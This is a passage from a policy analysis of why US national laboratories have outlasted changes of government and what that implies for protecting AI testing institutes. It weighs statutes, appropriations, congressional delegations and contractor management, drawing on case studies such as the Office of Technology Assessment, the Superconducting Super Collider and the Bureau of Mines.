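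Party consensus is harder to separate from ministerial support, because a British prime minister usually controls both the government and a majority in the Commons. Sunak still defends the institute he founded, and Labour adopted it. The American institute also has defenders in both parties, but they sit in Congress, while the officials who can give it orders work for the president. Most of the companies whose models the institutes test are American, and British ministers may find it easier to publish an embarrassing result about a foreign company. The British consensus has faced only one change of governing party, in 2024, because Starmer and Burnham are both Labour.

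## The view that statutes and appropriations protect an institution

Officials in both countries could rename, move and redirect the AI institutes without asking the legislature, because no statute prevented this. People who credit the law with the laboratories' survival think this explains most of the difference between the laboratories and the institutes. A new president takes over the laboratories along with the acts that assign the government the work they do, and cannot repeal those acts alone.

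### Why a statute is hard to undo

To repeal a statute, a president needs majorities in both houses of Congress, and usually 60 of the 100 senators must first vote to end debate. Even routine legislation can fall short of 60. On July 14, 2026, a motion to move ahead with the annual defense bill failed in the Senate on a vote of 50 to 46, according to MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate*. Repealing a laboratory's governing law would take the same 60 votes, and most senators care much less about that than about the defense bill. A statute stays in force if Congress does nothing, while an executive order lasts only until a president signs another one revoking it, as happened to Biden's order on AI.

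Jay Obernolte, a Republican representative from California, has led the effort to codify the US institute. MeriTalk's *Obernolte Plans to Introduce Bill to Permanently Establish CAISI* reports that he told a hearing it was "unhealthy for us to have every successive administration spin up a brand-new agency". Testing methods and companies' trust take years to build, so a body that starts again every four years would never get very good at its work.

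A statute doesn't protect a body from Congress, though. According to MeriTalk, two semi-independent bodies that Congress itself set up, the Space Development Agency and the Space Rapid Capabilities Office, would disappear under the House version of the defense bill. The Senate's 60-vote hurdle also makes it hard to pass a statute for a body that lacks one.

A statute can create an institution and set its name, its duties, its director's term and what it must report to the legislature. It usually doesn't determine how many people work there, what they study first or how competent the director is. These depend on appointments and annual budgets, and an administration can change them without breaking the law.

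### What the law fixes for the laboratories

The Atomic Energy Act of 1946, and the 1954 act that replaced it, made the Atomic Energy Commission responsible for supporting nuclear research and developing weapons, and let it hire contractors to do the work. Neither act assigned these duties to a particular laboratory. When Congress abolished the commission, and later its successor, it transferred the duties to the next agency. Most now belong to the Secretary of Energy.

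The legal view's best explanation for how the laboratories outlived their parent agencies is that Congress abolished the agencies but kept their duties in force, and the government carried out those duties at the laboratories. The Department of Energy Organization Act of 1977 also created a research office, now the Office of Science, whose director advises the secretary on managing the department's multipurpose laboratories. Congress evidently expected the department to have laboratories, but the act did not specify how many or which ones.

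Three laboratories have firmer protection. The 1999 act that created the National Nuclear Security Administration defines Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia as "national security laboratories" and gives the agency the mission of maintaining the nuclear stockpile. That act would constrain an energy secretary who wanted to take Los Alamos out of weapons work. None of these acts requires the department to keep Ames or the Princeton Plasma Physics Laboratory open.

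The Energy Policy Act of 2005 lists all 17 laboratories by name, but only to define "National Laboratory". The definition doesn't require anyone to keep a laboratory open or preserve its name. The Department of Energy has already dropped one of the listed names, the National Renewable Energy Laboratory.

Contracts and yearly budgets determine much of the rest, including who operates a laboratory, how many people it employs and how long a given machine keeps running. The legal explanation is therefore strongest for three of the 17 laboratories. The other 14 have also survived, so either yearly funding or something else besides their statutes protected them.

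### How a budget can protect a particular office

Congress funds NIST through three broad accounts, as a House Science Committee hearing document (2026) explains. The US institute's money comes from the research account, which also pays for NIST's laboratories. NIST decides how to divide each account unless Congress gives more specific instructions.

Congress can write a sum into the appropriations act, which makes it law. More often, the appropriations committees put the sum in a report or explanatory statement that accompanies the act. An agency has a strong reason to follow these documents, because the same committees decide its budget the next year, but the courts do not treat them as law. In *Lincoln v. Vigil* (1993), the Supreme Court let the Indian Health Service end a programme for disabled children. Committees had discussed the programme approvingly for years, but Congress had never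 set money aside for it in an act.

The US institute's money for 2026 has the weaker kind of protection. According to the Congressional Record (2026), the appropriations act gives its explanatory statement the same effect on the allocation of funds as a statement from a House–Senate conference committee. But a conference statement is itself guidance. As quoted by Federal Budget IQ, the explanatory statement provides "no less than" $55 million for NIST's AI research and "up to" $10 million of work through the center. Because the $10 million is a maximum, NIST could have given the center $1 million and still complied with the wording. House members (2026) asking for more NIST funding in April described the $10 million as "allocated" to the center, which overstates how well it was protected.

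NIST did not use this freedom to underfund the center. *NIST Budget Update* (2026), a June slide presentation by Thomas Gates and Christopher Szakal, lists a base of $11 million for the center and the administration's request to raise it to $28 million in 2027. The same request would have cut NIST's laboratory programmes from $843.9 million to $729.2 million. The center's protection here came from the president's priorities rather than from any legal requirement.

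The Manufacturing Extension Partnership, a NIST programme that helps small manufacturers, shows how much more Congress can do. The 2026 statement gives it $175 million, bars NIST from reducing the number of active centers, and requires at least 85 per cent of the money to go directly to them, Federal Budget IQ reports. The president requested no money for the programme in 2027, but House appropriators restored the $175 million, according to a summary by House Appropriations Committee Democrats. But the programme has centers across the country, which may be why Congress wrote the strict wording and House appropriators restored the money.

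Congress also limits how agencies move money after they receive it. The House Appropriations Committee's *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Bill, 2027* (2026), the report on the bill that funds NIST, calls for at least 30 days' notice before an agency uses funds to eliminate a programme, relocate employees, or reorganise or rename an office. It also calls for notice before a 5 per cent cut to a programme's funding or staff. For a center with $10 million, a 5 per cent funding cut would be $500,000.

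The rule requires notice but not consent, and the committee writes that it depends on mutual respect ("comity") between Congress and the executive. The committee threatens to write detailed limits into law and take away the agencies' flexibility if that respect breaks down. NIST follows the procedure at least sometimes. An organisation chart in its 2027 budget request reflects a reorganisation that went to the appropriations subcommittees on April 8 (NIST, 2026). Earlier appropriations acts contained similar rules, yet the institute took its third name about two weeks after the president's naming order. That was too little time for 30 days' notice, unless the department wrote to Congress before he signed the order.

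All these protections depend on the executive spending what Congress appropriates. Impoundment, the withholding of that money, led to several court cases in 2025 and 2026.

### The bill to codify the US institute

The US institute's duties currently appear on a NIST web page. The page, *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, describes the center as industry's "primary point of contact" in the government for testing commercial systems. NIST can edit the page at any time. A bill in Congress would put the duties into law.

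Obernolte introduced the *AI Security and Innovation Act* (H.R. 9363; U.S. House, 2026) on June 18, 2026, with three other Republicans and one Democrat, Valerie Foushee of North Carolina. The House Science Committee approved it 29–0 a week later. The White House's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, had told Congress that codifying the center was an "important part of the larger AI agenda", though he wanted the center to concentrate on standards. His support makes the bill more likely to become law, but it also suggests that the administration did not expect the bill to constrain it much.

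The House Science Committee worked from a revised text, the *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9363* (2026). It would require the Commerce Secretary to establish a "Center for AI Security and Innovation" inside NIST within 60 days and to appoint a director within three months. The director would have to evaluate advanced AI systems from the United States and foreign adversaries and set up voluntary testing agreements with developers. The center would have no power to regulate. The secretary would have to report to Congress each year on the center's budget, goals and staffing gaps.

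The revised text creates a Center for AI Security and Innovation, but the entry it adds to the law's table of contents still has "Standards" in place of "Security". Both names abbreviate to CAISI. If the bill passes, the institute will get its fourth name, and a president will need Congress to change it again.

The bill would authorize $20 million a year from 2027 to 2032, twice the 2026 figure but $8 million less than the administration had requested for 2027. Obernolte called the amount "insufficient" and proposed $100 million, then withdrew the amendment, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). He said nobody could yet know how much the center needed. The committee's chairman, Brian Babin, also supported an increase but did not want to endanger the bill's progress. Congress would still have to appropriate the money under either figure.

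Obernolte also withdrew an amendment to lift a cap on expert hires. The bill lets the secretary hire up to 15 scientists and engineers outside the ordinary federal rules, at up to the vice president's salary. The secretary could hire others through the normal process, which pays less. Fifteen is a small fraction of the British institute's technical staff, so if the center has to compete with AI companies for staff, the cap could matter more than the name or even the budget.

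### What the bill would have prevented

If this bill had been law at the start of 2026, the institute would have kept its name in October, and officials could not lawfully have told it to stop testing models altogether. Congress would also have had a yearly report to compare with the rumours about the center's staff and funding.

The bill would not have stopped the administration from removing Collin Burns or Chris Fall. It sets no term for the director, no limits on the reasons for dismissal, and no deadline for filling a later vacancy. It also would not have guaranteed public reports. Under the heading "optional publication", the director "may" publish an evaluation. Because the director makes that decision, officials would have needed the director's cooperation to impose a pause, but a secretary could dismiss a director who refused. The bill also requires the center to get a company's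 consent before publishing information it got from that company.

The June order that gave the National Security Agency the lead on cyber testing would probably have been lawful too. The bill would have given the center's director a place in any White House process on AI policy and the right to send recommendations directly to the National Security Council. That right would be less useful to a director whom the White House didn't trust.

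The protection would also be temporary, because the section that creates the center expires five years after enactment. If the law passed at the end of 2026, the section would lapse at the end of 2031, after the change of president in January 2029 but before the next one. Congress could renew it, but a statute usually stays in force until Congress repeals it, whereas the center would lose its legal basis if Congress did nothing.

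### Two failed bills and an uncertain third

Congress considered writing the AI Safety Institute into law in 2024, while Biden was still president. A Senate bill, the Future of AI Innovation Act, would have done this, and Obernolte's AI Advancement and Reliability Act would have created a similar center under another name. Committees approved both bills, but neither became law before that Congress ended in January 2025, the month Trump took office. The main section of the 2026 bill still has the heading "Artificial intelligence advancement and reliability".

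Obernolte's second attempt began as part of a much larger package, the U.S. House's *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), which he drafted with the Democrat Lori Trahan. The draft's most opposed provision would have overridden many state AI laws. The sponsors split the package into 11 bills so that each could go to the committee responsible for its subject. The split allowed the institute's supporters to vote for codification without taking a position on state laws.

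None of the 11 bills had reached the House floor by September 17, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). Obernolte hoped to recombine them for a vote in December, which could have tied codification to the disputed parts again. By the start of December, his partnership with Trahan was strained. Lau and colleagues cite a Politico report that Trahan was rewriting the package's main safety bill and might go ahead without Obernolte.

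There was no sign that Congress was codifying the center by another route. Congress often passes unrelated measures as part of the defense bill, but the AI provisions that lawmakers were trying to attach to it in November concerned chip exports. An appropriations act could name the center and fund it, but only for a year. The House Appropriations Committee reported its 2027 bill for NIST's parent department, *H.R. 8845* (2026), on May 15. In mid-November, six weeks into the fiscal year, Senate appropriators were still releasing proposals for other departments, according to MeriTalk.

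If H.R. 9363 does not pass before this Congress ends in early January, its supporters will have to start again. The Democrats who will then control both houses have many competing ideas. Senator Mark Warner, for example, wants NIST to lead a process for testing and verifying models, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). The law firm expects divided government to make the timing of any AI law uncertain. A unanimous committee vote shows that codification faces little opposition, but a bill also needs someone willing to give it scarce floor time.

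### The Office of Technology Assessment

The Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) is the hardest case for the legal view because it had nearly every protection a statute can offer. The Technology Assessment Act of 1972 created OTA to advise Congress on technical questions, set out its duties, and gave its director a six-year term. The act also put a board of senators and representatives in charge, with equal numbers from each party, so that neither party could control the office.

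Republicans won both houses in the 1994 elections and wanted to show that they would cut Congress's own spending. Congress stopped funding OTA's work, and the office closed in September 1995. The 1972 act stayed in force, so OTA still had legal duties and a prescribed board but no staff.

If Congress does nothing, a statute normally stays in force, but an appropriation runs out. OTA's opponents therefore never had to repeal the statute that created the office, because its supporters needed a new majority for its budget every year and failed to get one in 1995.

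Defenders of the legal view reply, fairly, that OTA worked for Congress, and that the law is supposed to protect institutions from presidents. No president could have closed OTA alone, and an executive agency with the same statute would have been safer from a new president than the US institute is now. But the 1994 elections changed the majority party in Congress, the branch that OTA served. An AI testing body that relied on Congress for protection would face the same danger whenever the majority changed.

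Supporters of this view can also point out that a surviving statute makes an institution easier to revive. Congress could reopen OTA with an appropriation and new appointments, without passing another founding law. Even so, OTA has stayed closed for more than thirty years. House appropriators proposed money to reopen it in 2019, but Congress left the money out of the final budget and relied on a technology team at the Government Accountability Office, its audit agency.

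Their best reply is that OTA shows why a body needs appropriations as well as a statute. This is true, but it makes the theory less informative, because a body that keeps both its legal basis and its money has already survived in most of the ways that matter. The statutes do not explain why Congress kept paying for the laboratories and stopped paying for OTA, since both had a basis in law.

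## The view that local jobs and congressional delegations protect the laboratories

The Office of Technology Assessment's staff worked in Washington, so few members of Congress had constituents whose jobs depended on the office. A national laboratory, by contrast, is often among the largest employers in its area, and some people think this is why Congress kept funding the laboratories. On this view, members defend the laboratory in their own district whichever party holds the White House, and whether or not a statute requires the laboratory to exist.

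### Who gains, who pays and who writes the budget

The National Laboratory of the Rockies employed more than 3,600 people before it laid off staff in February 2026, according to Colorado Politics' *Colorado’s federal energy lab hit with another round of 100+ layoffs* (2026). It received about $510 million from the Department of Energy for that fiscal year, or roughly $3 per federal income tax return. A taxpayer in Florida who thought the laboratory wasted half its money would be out less than $2 and would probably not write to a senator about it. The laboratory's employees and the local businesses they buy from have much more at stake.

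The few members of Congress who represent these people can win or lose votes over the laboratory's budget. Other members gain almost nothing by opposing it, and they may want help with a project of their own. Political scientists call this distributive politics, but it is better known as pork-barrel politics.

Committee seats give members with a laboratory in their state or district more power. The House and the Senate each have an appropriations subcommittee on energy and water, which writes the first version of the department's budget. Members often seek seats on subcommittees that fund something at home. The bill that funds the department also pays for harbours, dams and waterways. *Fleischmann Remarks at Rules Committee on H.R. 9022* puts the Army Corps of Engineers' share of the 2027 House bill at $9.8 billion. Members with no laboratory may well have a reason to vote for the bill because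 it funds a harbour at home.

Support from a congressional delegation could protect a laboratory from a new president because members of Congress often serve much longer than presidents do. Pete Domenici represented New Mexico in the Senate for 36 years.

### Where the laboratories are

The table below lists each host state's laboratory funding for fiscal year 2026, from the Department of Energy's *FY 2027 Congressional Justification Laboratory Tables* (2026). It also lists the parties of the state's two senators in the Congress that ends in January 2027.

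| State | Laboratories | Senators | Funding ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| New Mexico | Los Alamos, Sandia | Democratic | 8,331 |
| California | Lawrence Livermore, Lawrence Berkeley, SLAC | Democratic | 4,301 |
| Tennessee | Oak Ridge | Republican | 2,215 |
| Idaho | Idaho | Republican | 1,687 |
| Illinois | Argonne, Fermilab | Democratic | 1,636 |
| Washington | Pacific Northwest | Democratic | 776 |
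| New York | Brookhaven | Democratic | 741 |
| Pennsylvania, West Virginia, Oregon | National Energy Technology Laboratory | Mixed | 614 |
| Colorado | Rockies | Democratic | 510 |
| Virginia | Thomas Jefferson | Democratic | 230 |
| South Carolina | Savannah River | Republican | 219 |
| New Jersey | Princeton Plasma Physics | Democratic | 106 |
| Iowa | Ames | Republican | 49 |

Twelve of the 17 laboratories are in states with two Democratic senators, and those twelve received more than three-quarters of the money. Republicans controlled the White House and both houses of Congress when that budget became law, so the laboratories' protection did not come from having senators in the president's party.

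The local stakes are largest in a few states. The Department of Energy's *FY 2027 Congressional Justification State Tables* (2026) put its 2026 spending in New Mexico at $10.1 billion, or more than $4,500 per resident. That total includes weapons work and clean-up as well as the laboratories, and Los Alamos alone received $5.1 billion. Alabama received $5 million, or about a dollar per resident.

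The 15 host states have only 30 of the 100 senators. Their delegations can't pass a budget alone, so they need other members either to want something in the same bill or not to care.

### Delegations at work

Chuck Fleischmann, a Republican whose Tennessee district includes Oak Ridge, chairs the House energy and water subcommittee, according to the House Appropriations Committee's *Advancing American Strength* (2026). In the 2026 budget, Congress cut energy funding less than the president had requested. The law passed the Senate with 82 votes, and Oak Ridge's funding rose by 4.5 per cent. Fleischmann appears to have looked after his district, but the Senate probably deserves some of the credit, because the House's earlier bill would also have cut more than the final law did, according to Holland & Knight's *Congress Passes Fiscal Year 2026 Energy Funding Bill* (2026).

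Other laboratories' budgets that year did not closely match their representatives' committee seats. Brookhaven's funding rose by 10 per cent and Thomas Jefferson's by 17 per cent, though both are in states with two Democratic senators. Idaho's fell by 5 per cent. Mike Simpson, the Republican who represents the area around that laboratory, chaired a different appropriations subcommittee, which funds the Interior Department. The National Energy Technology Laboratory lost 21 per cent. One year of budgets is a crude test, since a laboratory's funding also changes as it builds large machines, but these budgets give little support to the idea that a well-placed member can reliably get more money for a local laboratory.

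Fleischmann's influence is easier to see in the 2027 bill, which gives $8.5 billion to the Office of Science, the office that oversees Oak Ridge. The president had asked for $7.1 billion, according to the Department of Energy's *Science FY 2027 Congressional Justification*. Yet Fleischmann's committee also gave the nuclear weapons agency, which has one of its plants in Oak Ridge, almost $6 billion less than the administration wanted, according to Defense Daily's *House Appropriators Pass Energy And Water Bill With Less NNSA Funds*. The Senate's draft did not come out until November, and Fleischmann had told a conference in Knoxville that he expected a final bill before December 11, according to Defense Daily's *Senate Energy & Water Draft Would Spend More Than House on NNSA*. He will lose the chair in January, when the Democrats take the House.

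Members of Congress sometimes ask for money that the president already wants to provide. In April 2026, Representative Susie Lee, a Nevada Democrat, pressed the energy secretary about unstable funding for her state's nuclear test site, according to Defense Daily's *Energy Secretary Stresses Importance Of NNSS And Non-Explosive Tests*. That month, the administration requested a 63 per cent increase in the site's budget. If Congress approves the increase, Lee will be able to claim some credit, but it would be hard to tell how much her pressure contributed.

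The same problem applies to Domenici and Lamar Alexander of Tennessee, Republican senators who each chaired the Senate's energy and water subcommittee. Many people regard both as great protectors of their states' laboratories. To confirm that, one would need to know what the laboratories would have received under a chairman from a state without a national laboratory, such as Alabama.

Local support also has limits. The national laboratory in Jefferson County, Colorado, is among the county's five largest employers, and a University of Colorado report put its economic impact at $1.9 billion in fiscal year 2023. It still laid off 114 workers in May 2025 and another 134 in February 2026. Brittany Pettersen, the Democrat who represents the district, criticised the cuts but did not stop them. A laboratory spokesman attributed the second round to funding levels and the department's priorities. The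 president's 2027 request would cut the laboratory's funding by 52 per cent, and Congress's response may show how much protection the laboratory has.

### What research on pork-barrel politics adds

*The Technology Pork Barrel*, by the economists Cohen and Noll (1991), examines federal programmes to develop commercial technology. Linda Cohen later said that only one of the six projects they studied, a NASA communications satellite, had been worth its cost (Michaud, *LINDA R. COHEN, Associate professor of economics, UC Irvine*).

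*The Political Economy of Government Programs to Promote New Technology* (2017) suggests that new technology is a poor vehicle for pork-barrel spending at first, but that once a project is under way, politicians have reason to rush the research and move on to a demonstration. This is plausible, because early research employs few people and nobody knows who will benefit from it, while a demonstration plant creates jobs in a particular place.

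The laboratories have long had buildings and employees who vote, so one would expect strong political support for keeping them. But Cohen and Noll studied projects meant to produce something a company could sell. Much of what the laboratories do has no commercial purpose, so those projects' low success rate is weak evidence about the quality of the laboratories' research. Cohen and Noll's work does suggest that local support can sustain a project that isn't worth its cost, which could include a weak laboratory, since it also employs people.

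### The Superconducting Super Collider

Local jobs and a powerful Texas delegation did not save the Superconducting Super Collider, a giant machine for smashing protons together. The energy secretary chose a Texas site in November 1988, two days after George H. W. Bush won the presidential election, according to Mervis in *Big Collisions Are In Store For The SSC*. Bush claimed Texas as his home state and strongly supported the project. Congress cancelled it in October 1993, nine months after Bill Clinton replaced Bush, having spent about $2 billion on it.

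In *Looking Back* (1993), published that same month, the American Institute of Physics (AIP) gave geography as one reason Congress cancelled the collider. The space station had many of the same problems, but it supported far more jobs in more places, and Congress kept it. A spokesman for the collider said the project was big enough for people to notice but did not provide enough jobs around the country to save it.

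The collider had supporters outside Texas. The House voted against it by 280 to 150 in June, according to AIP's *House Roll Call Vote on Cancellation of Superconducting Super Collider* (1993), and by 282 to 143 in October, according to AIP's *House Vote on Termination of the SSC* (1993). Texas had 30 House seats, so at least 113 of the October supporters came from other states. These votes can't show whether choosing Texas drove away members who had wanted the collider for their own states. That would require comparing how members from the losing states voted before and after the choice in 1988.

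Members had other good reasons to vote no. The collider's estimated cost rose from $4.4 billion to $5.9 billion and then $8.3 billion, according to Physics Today, and by 1993 the energy secretary would say only that it would be less than $11 billion. Members also wanted to cut the deficit. Of the 113 first-term members who voted, 81 opposed the collider, but nearly two-thirds of the longer-serving members did too, so inexperience was not decisive. In *A bridge too far*, Riordan (2016) blames management above all, arguing that the project was more than American particle physicists could manage and that a smaller collider would have been much more achievable. If he is right, a cheaper machine might have survived at the same site in Texas.

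The collider's cancellation also shows that a few appropriators can protect a project for years if their colleagues don't object, but that a majority can overrule them. After the House voted to end the project in June, its supporters on the appropriations committees kept critics out of the conference that reconciles the House and Senate bills, and funded the collider in full. House members resented this and voted in October to order their negotiators to terminate it. Senator Bennett Johnston of Louisiana, one of its main defenders, said that the negotiators would now give way, the Los Angeles Times (1993) reported. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Measure to Kill Super Collider Goes to Clinton*, the final bill put the $640 million meant for construction towards closing out contracts.

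### The Bureau of Mines

The Bureau of Mines did research on mining and minerals for the Interior Department. Unlike the collider, it was spread widely across the country, but Congress still voted in September 1995 to close it. *Update On The Continuing Functions Of The Former US Bureau Of Mines* (Murphy, 1997) lists closed research centres in Colorado, Minnesota, Nevada, Missouri, Utah and Alabama, as well as field offices in Colorado and Washington state. The mining industry had campaigned to save the bureau, according to The Northern Miner's *U.S. Bureau of Mines axed*.

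This was not enough, perhaps because the sites were small. Murphy reports that about 1,200 employees lost their jobs at 12 locations and about 600 at five others moved to other agencies. The sites averaged roughly 100 people each, compared with 3,600 at the Colorado energy laboratory. Few members of Congress would have had much to fear from the closure of such a small office.

Laboratories can also outlast the politicians who champion them. The National Park Service's *History of the Bureau of Mines Project* credits Senator Hubert Humphrey with the $1.5 million that built the Minneapolis centre around 1960. Humphrey died in 1978, and Minnesota's senators in 1995 had played no part in building the centre.

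In *The circumstances, events and politics leading the closure*, Daniel (2010) asks whether the politicians who closed the bureau were fully aware of what they were doing. Some of the bureau's work survived. Its materials research in Albany, Oregon, went to the Department of Energy, and Albany later became a site of the National Energy Technology Laboratory.

The two failures suggest that a body is safest when it has many jobs at each site and sites in many states. The collider's jobs were all in one place, the bureau had many sites with few jobs at each, and the laboratories have many jobs in many states. Three cases may be too few to establish the pattern, but comparing institutions under the same Congress helps. The members elected in 1994 wanted to cut spending everywhere, and they closed the Office of Technology Assessment and the Bureau of Mines but left the large laboratories open.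 The laboratories also designed nuclear weapons, so regional politics can't fully explain their survival.

### The case for a closure commission

If every laboratory has defenders in Congress, the government will find it hard to close or merge any of them, including those it no longer needs. The Department of Energy Office of Inspector General's *Management Challenges at the Department of Energy* (2011) put the cost of the 16 contractor-run laboratories at more than $10.4 billion a year. On average, 35 to 40 per cent of a laboratory's operating costs went on support such as security, legal services and utilities. Two laboratories that merged might need only one legal office. The inspector general doubted that the department could sustain this spending and proposed an independent panel like the ones that closed military bases.

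Those panels worked because each commission's list of bases to close took effect unless Congress voted to overturn it. Members with a base on the list could object, but each list affected only a minority of members, so the objectors lost. Four commissions recommended closing 98 major bases, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Military Base Closures*.

The Pentagon used this process on its own laboratories. According to a Defense Department memo leaked to the Project On Government Oversight, the Pentagon had closed 21 laboratories while the Department of Energy kept an oversized Cold War complex. Military laboratories also had employees and members of Congress to defend them, but many closed once those members could no longer block each closure separately. This is some of the better evidence that delegations matter, although the memo was written to criticise the Department of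 Energy, and the Pentagon's laboratories may have been smaller or easier to replace.

In 1995, Representative Joe Barton, a Texas Republican whose district had lost the Super Collider two years earlier, proposed a similar commission for the Energy Department's laboratories. Washington Technology's *Base-Closing Panel for Energy Department?* (1995) predicted that senators from states with laboratories would oppose him. In the House, Steve Schiff, a New Mexico Republican, sponsored a rival bill that told the energy secretary to define each laboratory's mission and streamline the laboratories "if necessary". Schiff chaired a science subcommittee, and AIP's *House Hearing on the Department of Energy National Laboratories* (1995) considered his bill the one to watch. At the hearing, the acting deputy energy secretary agreed that the department could probably close one of its 30 laboratories but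 did not say which.

Congress did not create Barton's commission. In 1997 a House bill to abolish the department revived the idea, and a Senate bill in the same Congress added a fast-track vote on the commission's report, but neither bill passed.

A weaker version did become law in 2014. Congress created a commission to ask, among other things, whether the laboratories were "appropriately sized", according to the Department of Energy's *About the Commission*. It could recommend changes but had no base-closure procedure to enact them. Tri-Valley CAREs, a group that monitors the Livermore laboratory, credited the commission to Senator Dianne Feinstein of California. Her state has three laboratories, so a home-state senator doesn't always resist scrutiny. Others did resist it, announcing a National Labs Caucus to oppose consolidation the day after the commission's second meeting, according to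 POGO's *Energy Labs Feel the Heat as Their Effectiveness Is Examined*.

Opposition also came from outside the Senate. The Department of Energy's *Summary of Written Public Comments* (2015) records that West Virginia's union federation objected, on behalf of 70,000 active and 70,000 retired members, to the commission's draft recommendation on the National Energy Technology Laboratory. The commission eventually asked the government to trust the laboratories more and oversee them less. POGO found this curious, and noted that Sandia had illegally used public money to lobby the federal government.

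Local resistance may not be the only reason the large laboratories stayed open. In 1995 a task force under Robert Galvin, a former head of Motorola, reviewed them for the energy secretary. Galvin thought the government might save 30 to 50 per cent of the $6.8 billion it spent each year on the ten largest, Physics Today (1995) reported. The task force named no laboratory for closure, according to AIP. Galvin had no voters to please, but he still preferred to cut the laboratories' costs rather than close one. The task force expected competition and more independence from the energy department to eliminate weak and duplicated work. Dana Rohrabacher, the Republican who chaired a House subcommittee on energy, told Galvin he was disappointed, AIP reported.

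## The view that management by contractors protects the laboratories

Galvin's task force wanted the laboratories to have more independence from the Department of Energy. Sixteen of the 17 already had some, because the department hires outside organisations to run them. Some people think this arrangement is why the laboratories have lasted. The Department of Energy (2021) writes that the model "is credited with being an important reason" for their vitality, but doesn't say by whom. The department has used the model for decades, so its assessment isn't neutral.

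### How an operating contract works

The department calls the agreement a management and operating contract. The government pays the costs, and the operator employs the staff. According to the DOE Office of Science's *Management & Operating (M&O) Contracts*, the government sets the research objectives and controls security, safety and spending, while the operator handles daily operations. The operator also chooses the laboratory's director, but the department must approve the choice.

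These contracts can last much longer than a presidency. Iowa State University won the current contract for Ames Laboratory in 2007, initially for five years. The university earned all 15 of the extra years available, and the department then added another five without inviting other bids, according to the DOE Office of Science's *Management and Operating (M&O) Contracts*. The contract now runs to the end of 2031, by which time it will have covered five changes of president, including the one due in January 2029.

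The department evaluates each operator every year, and the results affect the operator's fee and its chances of an extension. According to the Congressional Research Service, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's audit agency, found that the 2016 evaluations covered technical work better than costs. That made them less useful for deciding whether an operator deserved an extension.

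When a contract nears its end, the department can extend it or invite bids. GAO's *Contract Reform* names three situations in which the department had invited bids for its research laboratories: the operator was a for-profit company, the laboratory's mission was changing, or the operator had performed badly. In 2009 the department estimated that a competition took about 18 months and cost each bidder $3 million to $5 million, according to the Congressional Research Service. The government can also end a contract early, as it can with almost any federal contract.

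### The rules for FFRDCs

All 16 contractor-run laboratories are federally funded research and development centers (FFRDCs). Under the Federal Acquisition Regulation, the government's rules for buying goods and services, an FFRDC must meet a long-term research need that neither the agency's own staff nor ordinary contractors could meet as well.

Under the Federal Acquisition Regulation, the agency that sponsors a centre signs an agreement with it for at most five years, and can renew the agreement for up to five more after a review. The reviewers must consider whether someone else could do the work, whether the centre is efficient, and whether it has kept its objectivity and expertise. The regulation's *35.017-5 Terminating an FFRDC* requires a sponsor that no longer needs a centre to either transfer it to another agency or phase it out.

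An FFRDC may be given government secrets and companies' confidential data that an ordinary contractor would not see. In exchange, it must avoid conflicts of interest and keep its sponsor fully informed of its work. It may not use its special access to compete with companies for federal research contracts, though it can work for other agencies if no company can do the job. The National Institute of Standards and Technology, the US AI institute's parent agency, already has experience with this model because it sponsors a cybersecurity FFRDC run by the non-profit MITRE Corporation.

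These rules give a laboratory less legal protection than a statute would. The sponsoring agency can easily renew a laboratory's status, but it can also drop the laboratory, without a vote in Congress, by concluding that the need has gone. The executive branch can rewrite the regulation too, as it did in 2025 when it moved the FFRDC rules to a new subpart, though the Federal Acquisition Regulation's *Part 35* (2025) still has headings for sponsoring agreements, reviews and termination.

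### What the contracts are supposed to protect

The main argument for the contracts is that they keep most of the staff out of the civil service. A president can freeze federal hiring, as Trump did on his first day back in office in January 2025, or make it easier to dismiss civil servants. Such orders apply to the Department of Energy's own employees, but not directly to the contractor employees who do most of the department's work, such as Stanford University's staff at the SLAC accelerator laboratory.

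The contracts also let the laboratories pay higher salaries. GAO's *Federally Funded R&D Centers* (1996) explains that the government created the first federally funded R&D centres during the Second World War because federal limits on salaries and hiring kept it from recruiting the researchers it needed. These limits can still make it hard for government bodies, such as the US AI institute, to recruit scarce experts.

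A third argument is that contractors can more easily give honest advice. The Office of Technology Assessment's *A History of the Department of Defense Federally Funded Research and Development* (1995) points out that a federal employee may find it hard to criticise equipment that his own boss ordered. Someone who works for a separate organisation, perhaps in another city, has a little more freedom. In the 1950s, some of the military's research centres published long-range studies that disagreed with established policy. This independence would matter to any body that tests things for a government, but it depends on whether the sponsor is willing to renew a critic's contract.

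### The dismissals of February 2025

In February 2025 the Trump administration dismissed large numbers of probationary employees, who are mostly new to their federal jobs and have weaker protection against dismissal than other civil servants. Reuters (2025) reported that the Department of Energy laid off between 1,200 and 2,000 people, which was 9 to 14 per cent of its federal staff.

The National Energy Technology Laboratory, the only one the government runs itself, had around 1,400 staff in Pennsylvania, West Virginia and Oregon. The Pittsburgh Post-Gazette (2025) reported that about 55 of them received dismissal emails in the middle of the night on February 14. A few dozen others accepted the administration's offer of paid, deferred resignation. The laboratory was also under a media blackout and a temporary ban on submitting research for publication. The US AI institute reportedly received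 a similar instruction about its public reports the following year.

Two of the dismissed researchers had recently moved from contractor jobs to federal ones. Alexander Dudchenko left SLAC in 2024 to join the energy technology laboratory, lost his job in February, and accepted a post at SLAC a month later. The other scientist had worked at the laboratory for several years as a contractor's employee. He became a federal employee in 2024 to lead a project to manufacture a material that the United States was getting from China. If he had stayed with the contractor, the dismissal order wouldn't have applied to him. Two cases don't prove much about laboratories in general, but these show the effect of the employer unusually clearly.

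The order also applied regardless of what the laboratory's staff worked on. The laboratory specialises in fossil fuels, which the administration wanted to promote. Dudchenko developed software for extracting rare earth minerals from water, and Trump had just included critical minerals in his declaration of an energy emergency.

On March 13 a federal judge held that the dismissals were unlawful. The department told the affected employees the same day that they would return to their previous positions (Trznadel, 2025, *Rescission of Notification of Termination During Probationary/Trial Period*). The Supreme Court suspended the judge's reinstatement order in April. Some of the dismissed employees told the Post-Gazette that they weren't sure they would go back, because they expected more layoffs.

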